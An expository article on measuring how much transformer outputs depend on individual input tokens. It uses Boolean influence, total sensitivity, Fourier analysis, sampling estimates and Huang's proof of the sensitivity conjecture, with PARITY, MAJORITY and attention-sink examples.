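# Influence and sensitivity: measuring how much a neural sequence model depends on each input token

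## What it means for an output to depend on a token

In the study of neural networks that process text, the influence of an input token is a measure of how much the network's output changes when that token changes and all the others stay as they are. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character; the network takes a string of them and returns numbers, such as a score for a film review or the probabilities of the next word. The measure is older than the networks. Mathematicians developed it from the 1980s onwards for Boolean functions, whose input is a string of bits, and voting rules were among their first examples: there the bits are votes, and a voter's influence is the probability that this one vote decides the result when everyone else votes at random. Researchers have since carried it over to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to prove limits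 on what such networks can depend on and to explain why they learn some functions easily and others hardly at all. (The similarly named "influence functions" trace an output back to examples in the training data, which is a different matter.)

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) considers the review "Her acting never fails to impress". A sentiment classifier gives it a positive score, but replacing "never" with a mask, a blank token, makes the score negative. The output therefore depends on "never" in this review, and the size of the change measures how much. The effect can differ in other reviews. If a review mentions that it never rained during the shoot, masking "never" should barely change the score. Influence summarizes these effects in one number by averaging the squared change in the output over all inputs.

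Many practical problems require knowing which tokens an output depends on. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) gives two examples. Someone debugging a summary with an invented fact needs to know whether the fact came from the source document or from words the model had already written, and a safety researcher wants to find the part of a prompt that triggered a harmful answer. Nguyen mainly argues that such questions have no definite answer until one specifies the output and the candidate tokens. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", and so does "black" in the prompt. Which of them ranks highest depends on whether the model's own words count as inputs. In Nguyen's test on 120 questions, a standard attribution method assigned 29% of the credit for the next token to the model's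 own earlier words and 25% to the question. These figures concern one token given everything before it, not the answer as a whole, so they don't show that the prompt hardly mattered.

The mathematical theory avoids the difficulty by fixing both choices at the start. The output is a single number, and every input token is a candidate.

### Strings as corners of a hypercube

The theory also restricts the vocabulary to two tokens, −1 and +1, so an input of length $n$ is a string $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ in $\{-1,+1\}^n$. For $n = 3$, the eight possible strings are the corners of a cube, and an edge joins any two strings that differ in a single token. For larger $n$, the strings are the $2^n$ corners of a hypercube, with $n$ edges meeting at each corner. A network with fixed weights is then a function $f$ that assigns a real number to every corner.

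The string $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with token $i$ flipped. Strictly, $f$ depends on token $i$ if $f(x)$ differs from $f(x^{\oplus i})$ along at least one of the $2^{n-1}$ edges in direction $i$. For $n = 20$ there are 524,288 such edges, and a function that changes along only one of them still counts as depending on token $i$. This yes-or-no notion is not much use, so the theory averages over uniform random inputs, in which each token is independently −1 or +1 with probability one half.

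This leaves out much of real text. A language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more, so "change the token" is incomplete without a specified replacement. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that a larger alphabet can always be written in bits. But one word then takes up several bits, and flipping one of them swaps the word for whichever word has the neighbouring code. The assumption that inputs are uniformly distributed is a more serious problem, because almost every random string of English words is gibberish, and the sentences people actually write occupy a tiny and very uneven part of the space. Inside the network, tokens become vectors of real numbers, and Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) argue in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* that average sensitivity, the sum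 of all the influences, has no natural extension to such inputs.

Kang and colleagues map real text onto the hypercube differently. They fix one text and let each bit record whether a word is kept or masked. The six-word review above has 64 masked versions, and the classifier's score is a function on those 64 corners. This method doesn't simplify the model or the text, but every text now has its own function, so an average over masks of one review is not an average over reviews. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effect of interventions such as masking a token, and only if the model was trained on masked text. Otherwise the output may change simply because the input is unfamiliar. This problem does not arise for a network trained on uniform random bit strings, because flipping a bit produces another equally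 likely input.

### Four example functions

Four functions serve as test cases throughout the theory, and *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) uses all of them.

- PARITY is the product of all the tokens, $x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n$. It equals +1 when an even number of tokens are −1, and −1 otherwise.
- MAJORITY is +1 when more than half of the tokens are +1, and −1 otherwise.
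- FIRST is the first token, $x_1$. In the voting picture the first voter is a dictator.
- MEAN is the average of the tokens, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i$, a number between −1 and +1.

Among papers that write bits as 0 and 1, some define PARITY to accept an even number of 1s and others an odd number. Changing the definition only swaps the two outputs, so it doesn't affect how much the function depends on any bit.

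The table gives the four outputs for one string of length 5, and then for the same string with one token flipped.

| Input | PARITY | MAJORITY | FIRST | MEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + − + + − | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.2 |
| − − + + − (token 1 flipped) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| + + + + − (token 2 flipped) | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0.6 |

Flipping any single token changes PARITY, whatever the input string. It also always changes MEAN, but only by $2/n$. FIRST depends only on the first token. For MAJORITY, whether a token matters depends on the rest of the string. If five tokens split three to two, flipping any one of the three changes the result, but if all five are +1, no single flip does.

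Hahn (2019) points out in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that PARITY comes up whenever one evaluates nested negations, because the result depends only on whether the number of negations is even. In the small case of "never fails", each word reverses the verdict, so the two cancel.

### The transformer

The later proofs follow a change in one token through the network, so they need its parts in some detail. What follows is Hahn and Rofin's version. The network keeps a vector of $d$ numbers for each of the $n$ positions and revises these vectors in $L$ layers; $d$ is the width. Before the first layer, the vector at position $i$ is

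$$y_i^{(0)} = e(x_i) + p_i ,$$

where the embedding $e(x_i)$ depends on the token and the positional encoding $p_i$ on the place. Without $p_i$ the network could not compute FIRST, since nothing would mark a token as the first.

Each layer contains $H$ attention heads, which move information between positions. A head has three weight matrices, $K$, $Q$ and $V$ (key, query and value). Leaving out the indices for layer and head, it gives position $j$ a score as seen from position $i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

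$$a_{ij} = (K y_j)^{\top} (Q y_i), \qquad \hat a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(a_{ij})}{\sum_{s=1}^{n} \exp(a_{is})} .$$

The attention weights are positive and add up to 1. With four positions and equal scores, each position gets 1/4. Raising one score by about 1.1 triples its exponential, so that position gets 1/2 and the other three get 1/6 each. No finite score makes a weight zero, so in principle every token contributes to the output. This is called soft attention. Some proofs replace it with hard attention, which uses only the highest-scoring position.

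The head then forms a weighted average of value vectors, $b_i = \sum_j \hat a_{ij} V y_j$. When all the scores are equal this is a plain average, so a single head can compute MEAN with no effort at all. The layer adds the outputs of its heads to the vector that was already there and passes the sum through a small feed-forward network, the MLP:

$$Y_i = f^{\mathrm{MLP}}\Big(y_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} b_{i,h}\Big) .$$

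The $y_i$ inside the bracket is the residual connection, which carries each position's own contents from one layer to the next. The MLP works on each position separately. A change in token $j$ can therefore reach another position only through attention, and the $1/n$ bounds depend on this fact.

Layer normalisation comes last. It subtracts from $Y_i$ the mean of its $d$ entries and rescales the result:

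$$y_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{Y_i - \mathrm{mean}(Y_i)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(Y_i) + \varepsilon}} ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the entries and $\varepsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. This innocent-looking step causes most of the complications in the theory, because it can magnify. Take $d = 2$ and the vector $(0.01, -0.01)$, with variance 0.0001. If $\varepsilon = 0$, the output is $(1, -1)$, a hundred times larger. If $\varepsilon = 0.0003$, the factor is 50. In general the factor cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and with $\varepsilon = 0$ it has no ceiling. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, remark that the original definition of layer normalisation had no $\varepsilon$, but that every implementation they know of adds one.

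After $L$ layers the model computes its output from the last position, $T(x) = v_{\text{out}}^{\top}\, y_n^{(L)}$, where $v_{\text{out}}$ is a weight vector. The residual connection links token $n$ directly to the output, while all other tokens can affect it only through attention. To avoid giving an ordinary token this advantage, Hahn puts an end-of-sequence symbol in the last position, Kövér and colleagues append one as position $n+1$ and never flip it, and Chiang and Cholak put a special symbol at the front and take the output there. Papers also differ on where they place the MLP and the normalisation. Hahn and Rofin say that their results don't depend on where normalisation is applied, as long as it is applied at least once.

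In this model every position can attend to every other, as in encoders such as BERT. Models that write text from left to right mask out later positions, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same limits hold for them.

### Attention weights and dependence

A heat map of the weights $\hat a_{ij}$ does not necessarily show which tokens the output depends on. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this on recurrent networks with an attention layer, the standard design before transformers. They removed words one at a time and compared the change in the output with the attention on each word. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average agreement was about 0.3 for film reviews and as low as 0.05 for one class of newsgroup posts. In one scathing review, the attention fell on "waste", but they found other weights, concentrated on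 "was", that gave practically the same output.

Attention weights still carry some information about a token's influence. According to the 2022 survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that the most-attended tokens generally affect the output more than the least-attended ones. In *On explaining with attention matrices* (2024), Naim and Asher go further, arguing that the formal arguments against attention as explanation are wrong and that a reduced form of the attention matrix does have a causal role.

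In the transformer formula for $b_i$, each token contributes its attention weight times its value vector, so a large weight on a tiny vector adds almost nothing. This is common in language models. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, report that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads, although it is usually just a start marker. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, show examples from Llama-3.1-8B in which such a token adds very little to a layer's output. They also ranked the remaining tokens by several measures, blanked out the value vectors of the top or bottom ones in four models, and checked how much the predictions got worse. Of these measures, raw attention weights were the worst at identifying which tokens mattered.

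A standard discount on such "sinks" would not correct for this, because they vary too much. In most of the vision-language models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), the sinks inside the image take 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supply 3% to 16% of the size of the output. In Gemma 4's sliding-window layers, they supply most of the output's size.

A token that contributes little to one layer can still be important to the network. Haris and colleagues estimated the influence of each of 256 tokens in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B, using a version of the measure for real-valued inputs, and found that the first and last tokens were the most influential. A likely reason is that attention weights add up to 1, so any weight on an attention sink is unavailable to the other tokens, and altering the sink changes the weights on all of them.

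An attention map describes one head on one input and does not extend to the output, whereas a bound on dependence covers the whole network and all inputs. Hahn proved an early bound, showing that in a soft-attention transformer, exchanging any single token before the last changes the final vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by the input length $n$. The constant depends on the weights but not on the input. No such bound holds for recurrent networks in general, since one that tracks PARITY reverses its state after a single flip, however long the string. Such a bound does not identify which tokens matter, its constant may be so large that it is vacuous at realistic lengths, and, as Chiang and Cholak showed, it does not hold under layer normalisation with $\varepsilon = 0$. Where it applies, though, it can prove results that no collection of attention maps could. PARITY,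 written as $\pm 1$, changes by 2 at every flip, so a transformer with fixed weights to which Hahn's bound applies cannot output it once the string is long enough.

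## The influence of one token, total influence and sensitivity

PARITY changes at every flip of every token, but most functions change only at some. For a function with outputs −1 and +1, the influence of a token is the share of inputs at which flipping that token changes the output. In the terms of O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2021), token $i$ is pivotal at $x$ if $f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})$, and its influence is the probability of being pivotal at a uniform random string:

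$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(f) = \Pr_x\big[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big].$$

On the hypercube, the influence of token $i$ is the fraction of the $2^{n-1}$ edges in direction $i$ whose two ends have different outputs. In FIRST, token 1 has influence 1 and every other token has influence 0. In PARITY, every token has influence 1.

According to O'Donnell, the geneticist Penrose introduced the measure in 1946 and the lawyer Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965. Banzhaf used it to sue the county board of Nassau, New York, whose six votes had weights 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2, with 58 needed to pass a motion. Any two of the three heaviest votes add up to at least 59, while one of them plus all three lighter votes comes to at most 56. So a simple majority of the three heaviest votes decides every motion, and the other three votes are never pivotal, including the one with weight 21. A vote's weight doesn't by itself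 show how much the result depends on that vote, and the same is true of a token's attention weight.

### Outputs that are numbers or vectors

A network usually returns a real number, and then the size of the change matters as well as its frequency. The general definition averages the squared half-difference:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(f) = \frac14\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(f(x^{\oplus i}) - f(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

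The factor 1/4 makes this agree with the probability above. Outputs of −1 and +1 differ by 2, and a quarter of the squared difference is 1, so each pivotal input contributes 1 to the average. If the outputs are 0 and 1, the squared difference is already 1, and papers that use these outputs omit the factor. Minzer (2021), in *Topics in Combinatorics*, gives both definitions and points out that they differ by a factor of 4 for {0,1}-valued functions. The same classifier can therefore have an influence of 0.4 in one paper and 0.1 in another, if the second applies the factor 1/4 to 0/1 outputs.

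Multiplying the output by $c$ multiplies every influence by $c^2$. Influences from two networks are therefore comparable only if the outputs are on the same scale, or if each influence is divided by the variance of its network's output.

When the output is a vector, such as the final vector at the last position or the list of next-word probabilities, we use the squared Euclidean length of the difference instead of its square. Squared length is a sum over entries, so a token's influence on a vector is the sum of its influences on the entries. All the formulas below extend to vectors in the same way.

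### Total influence equals average sensitivity

The total influence $I(f)$ is the sum of all the influences. One can reach the same number by starting from the inputs. The sensitivity $s(f,x)$ is the number of tokens that are pivotal at $x$, and for real-valued functions Hahn and Rofin use the matching sum,

$$s(f,x) = \frac14\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x) - f(x^{\oplus i})\big)^2 .$$

Imagine a table with a row for each of the $2^n$ strings and a column for each of the $n$ tokens, whose entry is the squared half-difference for that string and that token. Averaging a column gives the influence of one token, and adding up a row gives the sensitivity at one string. The sum of the column averages equals the average of the row sums, so

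$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[s(f,x)\big] = \mathrm{Inf}_1(f) + \dots + \mathrm{Inf}_n(f) = I(f).$$

This is why transformer papers usually call total influence "average sensitivity".

For outputs in {−1,+1}, $I(f)/n$ is also the fraction of hypercube edges whose ends have different outputs. If we choose the output at each corner by a separate fair coin flip, each edge has different outputs at its ends with probability one half, so the expected total influence is $n/2$. A random Boolean function is therefore highly sensitive, about half as sensitive as PARITY.

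MAJORITY on three tokens is small enough to do by hand. Token 1 is pivotal exactly when tokens 2 and 3 disagree, which happens with probability 1/2, so each influence is 1/2 and the total is 3/2. Counting by strings gives the same:

| Strings | How many | Output | Sensitivity at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| two +, one − | 3 | +1 | 2 |
| one +, two − | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| − − − | 1 | −1 | 0 |

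The sensitivities add up to 12, and 12/8 = 3/2.

### The Fourier formulas

There is another way to compute influences, and most of the theory depends on it. For a set $S$ of positions, let $\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$. This is PARITY applied to the tokens in $S$ alone, with $\chi_\emptyset = 1$. Every real-valued function on the hypercube is a weighted sum of these products in exactly one way:

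$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x), \qquad \hat f(S) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(x)\chi_S(x)\big].$$

The numbers $\hat f(S)$ are the Fourier coefficients, and the degree of $f$ is the size of the largest $S$ with a nonzero coefficient. If $S$ and $T$ are different sets, the average of $\chi_S\chi_T$ is zero, because at least one token appears in the product only once and is equally often −1 and +1. So when we square $f$ and average, the cross terms vanish, which leaves Parseval's identity, $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \sum_S \hat f(S)^2$. We call $\hat f(S)^2$ the Fourier weight on $S$. The mean of $f$ is $\hat f(\emptyset)$, so the variance is the sum of the weights on the nonempty sets.

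Now flip token $i$. Every product that contains $x_i$ changes sign, and every other product stays as it was and cancels in the difference:

$$\frac{f(x) - f(x^{\oplus i})}{2} = \sum_{S \ni i} \hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x).$$

Squaring, averaging and applying Parseval's identity gives the influence of token $i$. Adding over all tokens counts each set $S$ once for each of its members, that is, $|S|$ times:

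$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(f) = \sum_{S \ni i} \hat f(S)^2, \qquad I(f) = \sum_S |S|\,\hat f(S)^2 .$$

If every output is −1 or +1, the weights add up to 1 and form a probability distribution over sets. Total influence is then the average size of a set drawn from that distribution, a kind of average degree.

For three-bit majority, the output agrees with $x_1$ on six of the eight strings, so $\hat f(\{1\}) = (6-2)/8 = 1/2$, and likewise for the other two tokens. The output agrees with the product $x_1x_2x_3$ only on the two unanimous strings, which gives $(2-6)/8 = -1/2$. These four weights of 1/4 already add up to 1, so nothing is left for any other set:

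$$\mathrm{MAJ}_3(x) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3 .$$

Token 1 appears in two of the four terms, so its influence is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The total is $3 \cdot \frac14 + 3 \cdot \frac14 = \frac32$, as before.

### The totals for the example functions

PARITY is the product of all $n$ tokens, with coefficient 1, so its total influence is $n$, the largest value possible for outputs in {−1,+1}. FIRST is $x_1$, so its total influence is 1. MEAN has coefficient $1/n$ on each single token, so each token has influence $1/n^2$ and the total influence is $1/n$.

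MAJORITY takes more work. For odd $n$, a token is pivotal exactly when the other $n-1$ tokens split evenly, so

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(\mathrm{MAJ}_n) = \binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}\,2^{-(n-1)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}} .$$

The approximation comes from Stirling's formula, which gives about $4^m/\sqrt{\pi m}$ for the middle binomial coefficient $\binom{2m}{m}$. Multiplying the approximate influence by $n$ gives a total influence of about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. At $n = 101$, the exact influence is 0.0796 and the exact total is 8.04, compared with 8.02 from the approximation.

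This average hides a very uneven distribution. With 101 tokens, flips matter only at strings that split 51 to 50, where each of the 51 tokens on the winning side is pivotal. About 15.8% of strings are of this kind, and at the remaining 84.2% no single flip does anything. (Hahn and Rofin put the sensitivity at nearly balanced strings at $n$. It is about half that, which leaves their growth rates unchanged.)

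No monotone function has a larger total influence than MAJORITY. A function is monotone if changing a token from −1 to +1 never lowers the output. For a monotone function with outputs in {−1,+1}, a pivotal token always pushes the output in its own direction, and its influence therefore equals the coefficient $\hat f(\{i\})$. Adding these up gives

$$I(f) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_x[f(x)\,x_i] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(x)(x_1 + \dots + x_n)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_x\big|x_1 + \dots + x_n\big| ,$$

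and MAJORITY reaches the right-hand side, because its output always has the sign of the sum. A total influence that grows faster than $\sqrt n$ therefore requires tokens whose effect changes direction with the context, as negations do.

A fifth function, AND, is +1 if every token is +1 and −1 otherwise. Token $i$ is pivotal exactly when all the other tokens are +1, so each influence is $1/2^{n-1}$.

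| Function | Influence of each token | Total influence | Total at $n = 101$ | Largest sensitivity at any input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | $1$ | $n$ | 101 | $n$ |
| MAJORITY ($n$ odd) | about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ | about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ | 8.04 | $(n+1)/2$ |
| FIRST | 1 for token 1, otherwise 0 | $1$ | 1 | $1$ |
| MEAN | $1/n^2$ | $1/n$ | 0.0099 | $1/n$ |
| AND | $1/2^{n-1}$ | $n/2^{n-1}$ | $8 \times 10^{-29}$ | $n$ |

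### What total influence implies about variance and degree

Two useful inequalities follow from the Fourier formula in a line each. In the variance, every nonempty set counts once, and in the total influence it counts $|S| \ge 1$ times, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \sum_{S \neq \emptyset} \hat f(S)^2 \le \sum_S |S|\,\hat f(S)^2 = I(f).$$

This is the Poincaré inequality. A function's total influence is at least as large as its variance. Equality holds when all the weight is on sets of size 0 and 1, as with FIRST (variance and total both 1) and MEAN (both $1/n$). Minzer applies the inequality to voting. If a function outputs −1 and +1 equally often, its variance is 1, so at least one token has influence $1/n$ or more. The Kahn-Kalai-Linial theorem improves on this bound.

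The other inequality limits the weight on large sets. Keep only the sets with more than $k$ members in the formula for $I(f)$. Each of them counts more than $k$ times, so

$$\sum_{|S| > k} \hat f(S)^2 \le \frac{I(f)}{k}.$$

A function with small total influence is therefore close to a polynomial of low degree: dropping the terms above degree $k$ gives a mean squared error of at most $I(f)/k$. If $I(f) = 2$, the terms of degree up to 40 account for all but at most 0.05 of the weight, whatever the length of the input. Haris and colleagues use this inequality as one of two ways to bound the high-degree part of language models.

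A large total influence doesn't imply that most of the weight is at high degree. MAJORITY on 101 tokens has 64% of its weight on single tokens, since each single-token coefficient equals that token's influence, 0.0796, and $101 \times 0.0796^2 \approx 0.64$. But its total influence is 8, so the inequality gives no information about degrees below 8. As $n$ grows, the inequality stops giving information at any fixed degree, although O'Donnell shows that for large $n$ all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of MAJORITY's weight stays at degree at most $9/\varepsilon^2$. The proof uses noise stability, which involves changes to all the tokens at once.

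The Fourier formula also limits the vectors inside a network. Suppose $F$ assigns a vector to every string so that any two strings that differ in $k$ places get vectors at least $k$ apart. Then some single flip must move the vector by at least $\sqrt n$. To prove it, compare each string $x$ with its opposite $-x$, in which every token has the other value. Reversing everything changes the sign of exactly the products with an odd number of factors, so

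$$\mathbb{E}_x\|F(x) - F(-x)\|^2 = 4\sum_{|S|\ \mathrm{odd}} \|\hat F(S)\|^2 \le 4\,I(F) = \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_x\|F(x) - F(x^{\oplus i})\|^2 .$$

The left side is at least $n^2$, so at least one of the $n$ terms on the right is at least $n$, and some flip moves the vector by $\sqrt n$ or more. O'Donnell credits this result to Enflo, who proved it in 1970. If a network's vectors barely move under any single flip, the network cannot keep very different strings proportionally far apart.

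### Resampling a token instead of flipping it

Flipping only makes sense for two-valued tokens, but the definition has an equivalent form without flips. If a number is equally likely to be $a$ or $b$, its variance is $((a-b)/2)^2$, which is exactly the quantity inside the definition of influence. So

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{z}\, f\big(x^{(i \to z)}\big)\Big],$$

where $x^{(i \to z)}$ is $x$ with a fresh random draw $z$ at position $i$ and all the other tokens unchanged. This works for any alphabet and any distribution of each token, provided the tokens are independent.

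O'Donnell gives an example with two tokens, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and a function that is 1 if both are c and 0 otherwise. If the second token is a or b, resampling the first changes nothing. If the second token is c, the output is 1 with probability 1/3, so its variance is $\frac13 \cdot \frac23 = \frac29$. The second token is c with probability 1/3, so the influence of the first token is $\frac13 \cdot \frac29 = \frac{2}{27}$.

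When the outputs are still −1 and +1 but the tokens come from a larger alphabet, the influence is twice the probability that resampling the token changes the output. The same factor of 2 appears for bits, because a fresh draw repeats the old value half the time.

Variance-based sensitivity analysis, a method for finding out which inputs of a simulation matter, uses a normalized form of influence. An input's total-effect index is the expected variance of the output when all other inputs are fixed, divided by the output's total variance, or $\mathrm{Inf}_i(f)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$. The first-order index counts only the input's effect on its own, which for bits is $\hat f(\{i\})^2/\mathrm{Var}(f)$. In three-bit majority, each token has a first-order index of 1/4 and a total-effect index of 1/2, and the difference comes from the three-way product. In PARITY with two or more tokens, every first-order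 index is 0 and every total-effect index is 1, so measuring only each token's separate average effect would wrongly suggest that PARITY does not depend on its input.

The Fourier formula also has a counterpart, which uses the ANOVA (or Hoeffding) decomposition to split $f$ into a part for each set $S$ of tokens. The influence of token $i$ is the sum of the mean squares of the parts whose set contains $i$.

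Flipping a token and resampling it give matching measures of influence when tokens are independent, but the measures can differ when tokens are dependent. *Discrete Isoperimetric Inequalities via Curvature* (2026) keeps the flip for strings from an arbitrary distribution, defining influence as the probability that token $i$ is pivotal when $x$ follows that distribution. Suppose two tokens are always equal, ++ or −− with probability one half each, and let $f$ be the first token. Flipping token 1 always changes the output, so its influence by flips is 1. But token 2 determines token 1, so the expected variance given token 2 is 0. Natural text is full of such near-duplicates. Flipping a token can require evaluating the model on a string that never occurs, such as +− in this example, while conditional resampling can hide a real dependence on the token. Both definitions are valid, but a reported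 influence for real text is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

### Estimating influence by sampling

For a network with 256 input tokens, nobody can average over all $2^{256}$ strings, but a random sample is enough. Draw $m$ random strings, run the network on each string and on the version with token $i$ flipped, and average the squared half-differences. If the outputs lie between −1 and +1, every term lies between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the error:

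$$\Pr\big[\,|\text{estimate} - \mathrm{Inf}_i(f)| \ge t\,\big] \le 2e^{-2mt^2}, \qquad \text{so } m = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2} \text{ strings suffice}$$

for an error below $t$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. An error below 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 strings, and twice as many runs of the network. Halving the error quadruples the cost. The length of the input doesn't enter at all.

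Estimating every token's influence takes more runs as the input gets longer. The same random strings can be used for all the tokens, but each string needs $n+1$ runs, and $\ln(2n/\delta)$ has to replace $\ln(2/\delta)$ for all the estimates to be accurate at once. For 256 tokens, this comes to about 46,200 strings and 12 million runs.

We can estimate total influence alone with far fewer runs by choosing both the string and the position at random, averaging the squared half-differences, and multiplying by $n$. The multiplication magnifies the error by $n$, so keeping the error in the total below $\tau$ takes $n^2\ln(2/\delta)/(2\tau^2)$ pairs. For 256 tokens and $\tau = 1$, that is about 121,000 pairs. Measuring the full sensitivity at each string instead is rarely worth the extra runs. For MAJORITY on 101 tokens, a single random flip (two runs) estimates the total with a standard deviation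 of 27.3, while testing every token of a string (102 runs) only lowers it to 18.6. With 10,000 random flips, the standard error is about 0.27 on a true value of 8.04.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a worst-case bound, and the real error can be far smaller. For MEAN, every flip gives the same squared difference, so a single sample is enough. In practice one would report the standard error of the sample, but this can mislead when large effects are rare. In AND on 20 tokens, token 1 is pivotal at 2 of about a million strings. A sample of 10,000 strings would almost certainly contain neither, so the estimate and its standard error would both be zero. When a two-valued function doesn't change in any of $m$ trials, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the influence is below about $3/m$, which is 0.0003 here.

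With a larger vocabulary, we instead resample the token and average half the squared difference between the two outputs. The expected value of this quantity is the variance in the formula above. Each term in the average can be as large as 2, so the worst-case guarantee requires four times as many strings, about 73,800 for an error of 0.01.

### Average and worst case

AND is the standard example of why averages can mislead. On 20 tokens its total influence is only $20/2^{19}$, or about 0.00004, but its sensitivity at the all-ones string is 20, because any single flip turns the output from +1 to −1. The 20 neighbouring strings have sensitivity 1, and all the others have sensitivity 0. Similarly, if a network behaves differently on one exact trigger phrase, its average sensitivity over random inputs would hardly reveal the trigger.

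The total is tiny partly because AND is almost constant. Its variance is about $4/2^n$, and dividing the total influence by the variance gives about $n/2$, the same as for a completely random function. So AND is very sensitive relative to how much its output varies.

The worst-case measure is the maximum sensitivity, $s(f) = \max_x s(f,x)$, for functions with two output values. It still considers only one flip at a time, so it misses changes that take several tokens together. Block sensitivity covers these. At an input $x$, it is the largest number of disjoint groups of tokens such that flipping all the tokens of any one group changes the output, and $bs(f)$ is its maximum over all inputs. A group may consist of a single token, so $bs(f) \ge s(f)$. (Researchers later adapted block sensitivity to words in sentences.)

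Sensitivity and block sensitivity can differ, as they do for a function by Rubinstein discussed in *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture* (Hatami, Kulkarni and Pankratov, 2010). A small version has 16 tokens in four rows of four. The output is +1 if at least one row reads + + − − or − − + +, and −1 otherwise. When all the tokens are −1, no single flip changes the output, but flipping the first two or the last two tokens of any row does. These pairs form eight disjoint groups. The largest sensitivity at any input is only 4. If exactly one row has a right pattern, flipping any of its four tokens breaks the pattern. If no row has one, each row has at most one token whose flip would complete a pattern. In larger versions, block sensitivity grows as half the square of sensitivity.

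In 1992 Nisan and Szegedy asked whether the gap could be much larger than that, or whether some fixed power of $s(f)$ always bounds $bs(f)$. The claim that it does became known as the sensitivity conjecture. It stayed open for almost thirty years, and the best upper bounds on block sensitivity were exponential in sensitivity. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, settled it by proving that every function with two output values satisfies

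$$s(f) \ge \sqrt{\deg(f)} .$$

Tal had already shown that $bs(f) \le \deg(f)^2$, and combining this with Huang's result gives $bs(f) \le s(f)^4$. When Huang wrote, the largest known gap between $bs(f)$ and $s(f)$ was roughly quadratic, so the best possible exponent was between 2 and 4.

The proof first takes the case where $f$ has degree $n$, so its coefficient on the full set is not zero. Multiplying $f$ by PARITY gives $g(x) = f(x)\,x_1\cdots x_n$. The mean of $g$ is that coefficient, so $g$ takes one of its two values on more than half of the corners. Let $H$ be the set of these corners. Two neighbouring corners in $H$ have the same $g$ but opposite PARITY, so $f$ differs between them. The number of neighbours that a corner of $H$ has inside $H$ is therefore its sensitivity. Gotsman and Linial found this translation in 1992. It leaves a question about the cube alone, namely whether every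 set of more than half the corners contains a corner with at least $\sqrt n$ neighbours in the set.

Huang answered it with a matrix that has a row and a column for each corner. Its entries are +1 or −1 for neighbouring corners and 0 for all other pairs, with the signs given by

$$A_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_n = \begin{bmatrix} A_{n-1} & I \\ I & -A_{n-1} \end{bmatrix},$$

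where $I$ here is the identity matrix. Multiplying out shows that $A_n^2 = nI$, so every eigenvalue is $\sqrt n$ or $-\sqrt n$. The diagonal is zero, so the eigenvalues add up to zero and half of them are $\sqrt n$. The eigenvectors for $\sqrt n$ thus fill a space of dimension $2^{n-1}$. The vectors that are zero outside $H$ fill a space of dimension at least $2^{n-1}+1$. In a space of dimension $2^n$, the two must share a nonzero vector $v$. Take the corner $u$ where $|v_u|$ is largest. Row $u$ of the equation $A_nv = \sqrt n\,v$ expresses $\sqrt n\,v_u$ as a signed sum of the entries of $v$ at the neighbours of $u$ in $H$. None of these is larger than $|v_u|$, so there must be at least $\sqrt n$ of them.

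If the degree is $d < n$, we can choose a set of $d$ tokens with a nonzero coefficient and fix the others at arbitrary values. The remaining function of $d$ tokens still has degree $d$, and fixing tokens cannot raise the sensitivity.

Earlier work had shown that several measures of a function's complexity, including degree, block sensitivity and decision-tree depth, are bounded by fixed powers of one another. Decision-tree depth is the number of tokens one has to read in the worst case to compute the function, when each token read may determine which to read next. The theorem added sensitivity to this group, so a function with low sensitivity at every input also has low degree, block sensitivity and decision-tree depth.

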